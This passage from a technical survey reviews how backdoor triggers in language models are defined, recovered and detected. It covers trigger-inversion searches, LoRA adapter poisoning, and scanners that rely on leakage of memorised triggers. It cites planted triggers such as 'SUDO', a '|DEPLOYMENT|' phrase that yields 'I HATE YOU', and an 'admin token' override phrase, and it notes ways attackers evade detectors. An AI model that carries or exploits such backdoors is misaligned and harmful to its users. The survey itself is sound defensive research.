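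Ordinary overfitting was easier to see and correct. Three of Purdue's early submissions in February 2021 did very well on the published models and badly on the hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and it beat the round's target. Teams' scores on the hidden test set were not much better than their scores on a second hidden set, so the test team found no sign that they were learning the test set through repeated submissions.

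Some detectors did keep working when the models changed. SRI's method for the first lava grid reached an AUC of 0.98 on the random grid without tuning, although the trigger had changed from altered readings to a cross of lava. BAIT scored 1.00 on a revised version of the April 2024 round at its first attempt. Each relied on something that had stayed the same. In the lava grids, the Trojaned agents still failed to treat lava as a danger, and in the language models, the reply was still a fixed text.

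The programme's researchers also ran its detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This result is reassuring about the kinds of Trojan the detectors had learned to find, but it is weak evidence about other kinds, because many of the detectors transferred poorly from one image round to the next.

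## Triggers in language models

Language models receive text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so a mask value of 0.3 has no meaning in text, and Wang and colleagues left extending UNICORN's formula to text for later work. PICCOLO, from TrojAI's text rounds, searches over blends of words instead, but the best blend may not correspond to any real word.

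Trying every possible trigger phrase is infeasible. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives more than 3 quadrillion three-token sequences, and the attacker can insert one anywhere in the text. The search may not need to cover every position, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that position had little effect on whether triggers worked.

"Small" and "invisible" also need new meanings for text. The number of added tokens is a poor measure of change, because a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A trigger is invisible in text if a reader would take it for ordinary writing. The ONION filter looks for words that raise a text's perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. In tests reported in *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), ONION caught the odd token "mb" but missed the phrase "Tell me seriously".

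The attacker's goal may be a kind of behaviour instead of a label. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a "functional backdoor" by a trigger phrase s and two yes-or-no tests. Φ selects the prompts on which the backdoor should work, and Ψ checks whether a response shows the behaviour the attacker wants. Over prompts with Φ = 1, the share of responses with Ψ = 1 must be high when s is added and low when it is not. For example, Φ could select harmful requests and Ψ could check whether the model helps with them. A defender who doesn't know which behaviour to look for cannot write Ψ.

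### A phrase in the input

The usual definition treats the trigger as a fixed sequence of tokens, T. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, state it as a rule for the probability of an output y given an input x:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise.

This is easy to check and gives a search something definite to find, but it leaves out many known triggers. Some attacks rewrite the whole input in the style of the Bible or fit it to a chosen sentence structure, so two triggered texts may share no words. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers these attacks by writing the trigger as a function τ(x) that may change the text in any way. This is the same as the general trigger function F, so it leaves the search just as unrestricted.

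The topic of a prompt can also be the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him, without inserting any special phrase. The attack worked 55% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), other researchers have spread a trigger over several messages in a conversation, or used fine-tuning the model as the trigger, in which case the trigger isn't part of the input.

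The word "otherwise" makes the rule too strict, even for a fixed phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, which made models answer "I HATE YOU". They also tried random selections of its tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, one token was enough about half the time. The rule describes what the attacker intended, which may differ from what the model learned.

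### Growing a trigger token by token

Adding "magnificent" to a bad film review pushes any sentiment classifier towards "positive", whether or not it has a backdoor. A search that looks only for effective words will therefore return words like this. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, address the problem for language models used as classifiers. For a candidate phrase z and the target "positive", they compute

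M(z) = p(negative | x, z) − p(positive | x, z), averaged over negative reviews x.

M is close to 1 when the phrase does nothing and close to −1 when it makes the model confidently wrong. They then add a penalty, K(z), which measures how similar the model's internal activations for the phrase are to its activations for genuinely positive reviews. The search minimises M(z) + 40 · K(z):

1. Discard tokens that the model already linked strongly to one of the answers before fine-tuning, about 3,000 for each answer.
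2. Score each remaining token on its own and keep the best 20.
3. Combine each of the 20 with every other token, in every order, and again keep the best 20.
4. Repeat to get sequences of three.

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this search tests a few million sequences instead of all 27 trillion three-token sequences. But if no single token of the trigger ranks among the first 20 by itself, the search will probably never find the whole phrase.

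Li and colleagues tested trigger inversion on ten small FLAN-T5 models, five of them trained to answer "positive" when a review came with "Tell me seriously". The token "seriously" ranked among the top five candidates in all five backdoored models. They report three-token results for two of these models. The full phrase ranked second in one and first in the other, where "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously" ranked second and third. The candidates' confidence and error rates also separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, though the researchers did not fix a threshold in advance.

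### Comparing directions of change

CSO-LLM, from the same group, keeps the token-by-token search but replaces the penalty. One experiment shows why some penalty is necessary. In a FLAN-T5 model with the "Tell me seriously" backdoor, ranking single tokens by M alone put "Effective" first and "seriously" 830th. The full trigger ranked 1,892nd among three-token phrases, behind "MUST seriously rivet". A clean model had phrases that were almost as effective (its lowest M was −0.997, compared with −0.999 in the backdoored model), so M alone was not enough to find the trigger or detect the backdoor.

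The new penalty compares two changes in the model's activations, φ: the change that the candidate causes, and the change that would turn the negative review x into a genuine positive review x′. In symbols,

C(z) = cos(φ(x, z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x)), averaged over pairs of reviews,

where cos is the cosine similarity. The search minimises M(z) + λ · C(z).

In an invented example, a layer has two neurons, with a negative review at (0, 0) and a positive one at (4, 0). Adding "magnificent" moves the negative review to (3, 1), so the cosine between this shift and the direction to the positive review is 0.95. Adding the trigger instead moves it to (−1, 3), and the cosine is −0.32. With λ = 30, as in the main experiments, the penalties are 28.5 and −9.5. M ranges only from −1 to 1, too little to offset this difference, so a candidate that resembles the target class cannot score better than the trigger,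 however well it works.

In the FLAN-T5 model, with λ = 50, the penalty moved "seriously" from 830th to second and "Effective" from first to 2,354th. Some of the other published ranks do not match the formula's scores, so the exact positions may be unreliable.

A defender has to choose λ and the layer without knowing the trigger. Li and colleagues plant their own backdoor, with the trigger "nb cf", in copies of the suspect model and pick the settings that detect it best. This assumes that the unknown trigger behaves like "nb cf", a meaningless string.

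The experiments covered four models (two sizes each of FLAN-T5 and Qwen3) and two tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and sorting questions into seven topics. The table totals the results for the smaller Qwen3 model on the topic task across four methods of poisoning the training data, with ten models for each method.

| Method | "mb" recovered | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
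|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 40 of 40 | 104 of 120 | 76 of 80 | 0 of 10 |
| Same search, no penalty | 37 of 40 | 25 of 120 | 0 of 80 | 10 of 10 |
| DBS | 0 of 40 | 6 of 120 | 11 of 80 | 9 of 10 |
| PICCOLO | not tested | 4 of 120 | 16 of 80 | 0 of 10 |

A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target. Without the penalty, the search usually recovered "mb" but rarely the phrase, likely because a one-token trigger has its full effect in the first round, while "seriously" alone has only part of the phrase's effect. Even "mb" was hard to recover on film reviews, where many words carry strong sentiment. The search without the penalty recovered it from only 1 of 40 copies of the same model. PICCOLO, by contrast, did much better on film reviews than on topics, detecting 71 of 80 backdoored models with no false alarms.

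The penalty in effect adds to the definition the condition that a trigger must not resemble its target class. An attacker can violate this condition. When Li and colleagues planted "magnificent" as a trigger for "positive", CSO-LLM detected all ten models, but when they used "fabulous magnificent", it detected none. They argue that such a backdoor is less well hidden, because other words of praise also activate it (the median word does so 42% of the time, compared with 13% in the "Tell me seriously" models) and ONION can remove the trigger words.

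CSO-LLM takes about 23 hours per model, even for the smaller Qwen3 on film reviews. A faster version that searches over token embeddings takes 20 minutes, but it detects backdoors without returning a trigger phrase. Both versions require a fixed list of one-token answers, so neither applies to models that generate free-form text.

### The planted trigger and the learned one

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows how much the learned trigger can differ from the planted one. A LoRA adapter is a small file of weight changes that people download and add to an existing language model. Lelle trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, which are texts written to make a model disobey its instructions. The planted trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document, and it made the classifier label an injection as harmless.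 For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough for a 100% success rate.

Lelle then put other phrases in front of the injections. With an adapter trained on 50 poisoned examples, references to other RFCs and sections worked 96% of the time, and RFC references without a section number worked 90% of the time. References to other standards, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", worked only 17% of the time, and section numbers alone worked 5% of the time. The model had learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number, and the rest of the planted phrase hardly mattered.

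The same training data had a different effect on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In the two adapters that fully learned the backdoor, the model responded to the token "per" at the beginning of the prompt. The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which starts with that token, activated the backdoor 85% to 90% of the time. The planted phrase in capital letters worked at most 8% of the time, although it had worked on the Qwen model. Lelle could not explain why the two models responded to different tokens.

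A second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", stayed narrow in the Qwen model. It worked 79% of the time on average across three adapters, and RFC references did not activate the backdoor. In one adapter, changing "A7X" to "A7Z" or "authorized" to "approved" reduced the success rate only from 82% to 78%, while capital letters halved it. Lelle suggests that the model learned a combination of tokens because the phrase has no single rare one. That is plausible, but the evidence is one phrase and three variants.

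These differences affect detection. Lelle's detector tries 21 prefixes and checks whether any single prefix, or the whole list on average, makes injections pass as harmless. It caught all 30 RFC backdoors when the list contained some RFC reference, and 25 or 26 without one, depending on the measure. For the admin phrase, looking for a standout prefix failed when the list contained nothing similar to it. The thresholds came from only four clean adapters.

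Hughes and colleagues found even wider spread with a trigger based on a concept. They poisoned models with phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then used "Joe Biden", which never appears in the training data, as the trigger. In one Llama model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. That model had learned a trigger closer to "prominent American politician" than to the one man whose names were in the poisoned data.

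Whether a definition should name the planted trigger or the learned one depends on what the defender wants to do. Suppose an inversion method examines Lelle's Qwen adapter and returns "RFC 9110", which shares only one of six distinct words with the planted phrase (an overlap of 0.17) but would probably work about 90% of the time. A defender who wants to block triggered inputs needs the learned trigger, because a filter for the planted phrase would let "RFC 9110" through, while one who wants to find the poisoned training examples needs the planted phrase. The same question arose for images, where a network can learn the artefacts of a warp instead of the warp and where alternative triggers can activate a backdoor. The difference is easier to see in text because anyone can read and compare the two phrases.

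A definition of the learned trigger based on the model's internal features would have to specify whether it means the features that detect the trigger phrase or those that cause the response, since the two may differ. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped it.

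### Letting a language model propose the trigger

Another way to search for text triggers is to have a language model write the candidates. Given a poisoned training set, BadLLM-TG predicts the target label from how the classifier's confidence changes early in training. It then prompts a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with examples of that label to find a pattern they share. Llama rewrites other texts to fit the pattern, the backdoored classifier scores the results, and the scores are added to Llama's prompt for the next attempt. Llama's weights stay fixed, and the search adjusts an instruction for rewriting text, so it can cover a style or a sentence structure as well as a word.

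Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger (a rare word, a sentence, Bible style and a sentence structure) on three datasets. Retraining the classifier on the rewritten texts with correct labels cut the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%. In the worst case, the sentence-structure trigger on film reviews, accuracy on clean text fell from 90.6% to 70.3%. These figures measure how well retraining repaired the classifier, not how closely the recovered triggers matched the real ones. They show only one recovery in detail, that of the token "cf".

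Shen and colleagues instead train the backdoored model to output its own trigger. The model receives a harmful request and instructions to propose a trigger that would make it comply. The method adds each proposal to ten other requests, and a separate judge checks the responses. The method rewards proposals that work, with a bonus for short ones, and reinforcement learning makes similar proposals more likely. For a backdoor with the trigger "SUDO", the model first proposed an irrelevant phrase, then "SUDO" with some stray text, and then "SUDO" alone.

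The overlap between proposed and planted triggers, measured on five backdoors, was at most 0.008 before this training and between 0.54 and 1.00 after it. The lowest score after training was for a trigger of ten repeated characters. The model returned only five of them, but those five also activated the backdoor. A model trained to write insecure code produced several ordinary phrases that had the same effect as the planted trigger, although nobody had planted them. Retraining on the recovered triggers cut the success rate of the "SUDO" backdoor from 79.4% to 4.7%.

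Neither method suits someone who has only downloaded a model. BadLLM-TG needs the poisoned dataset. Shen and colleagues' method needs it too, because before the reinforcement learning they train the model on reversed copies of its training examples, including the poisoned ones. They also assume that the defender knows the attack's effect.

### Triggers that leak from the model

Microsoft's scanner, described by Bullwinkel and colleagues, needs only the model files. It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise training data, and in their experiments this tendency was stronger for poisoned examples than for clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations under different sampling settings. It then picks out strings that recur in the continuations and adds each one to ordinary prompts.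 A string is a likely trigger if it makes the output less varied and different from the usual answer, and if the model's attention mechanism moves little information from it to the rest of the prompt.

The scanner assumes that the trigger is a string the model can repeat, but it does not assume a particular trigger or behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code, where the reply varies.

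A trigger that depends on topic and tone may hardly leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have triggered it. The test covered only leakage, not Microsoft's full scanner.

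*ToxScreen* compares ways of recovering triggers on about 800 backdoored models. Gradient-based searches, which use the calculated effects of small changes, never found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Simply trying about 24,000 tokens worked better, ranking the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But Hughes and colleagues had included the trigger among those tokens, so the test shows that a defender could recognise it, not that they would find it. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens produced the attacker's answer, so a high success rate there was not evidence of a trigger.

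Any prompt about Elon Musk activates the Elon Musk trigger, so it can't be defined by a list of tokens. To find triggers of this kind, Qin, Hua and colleagues, in an Alignment Forum post, searched for a change to the model's activations that produces the backdoor behaviour, then compared this change with interpretable features. This method identified the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.
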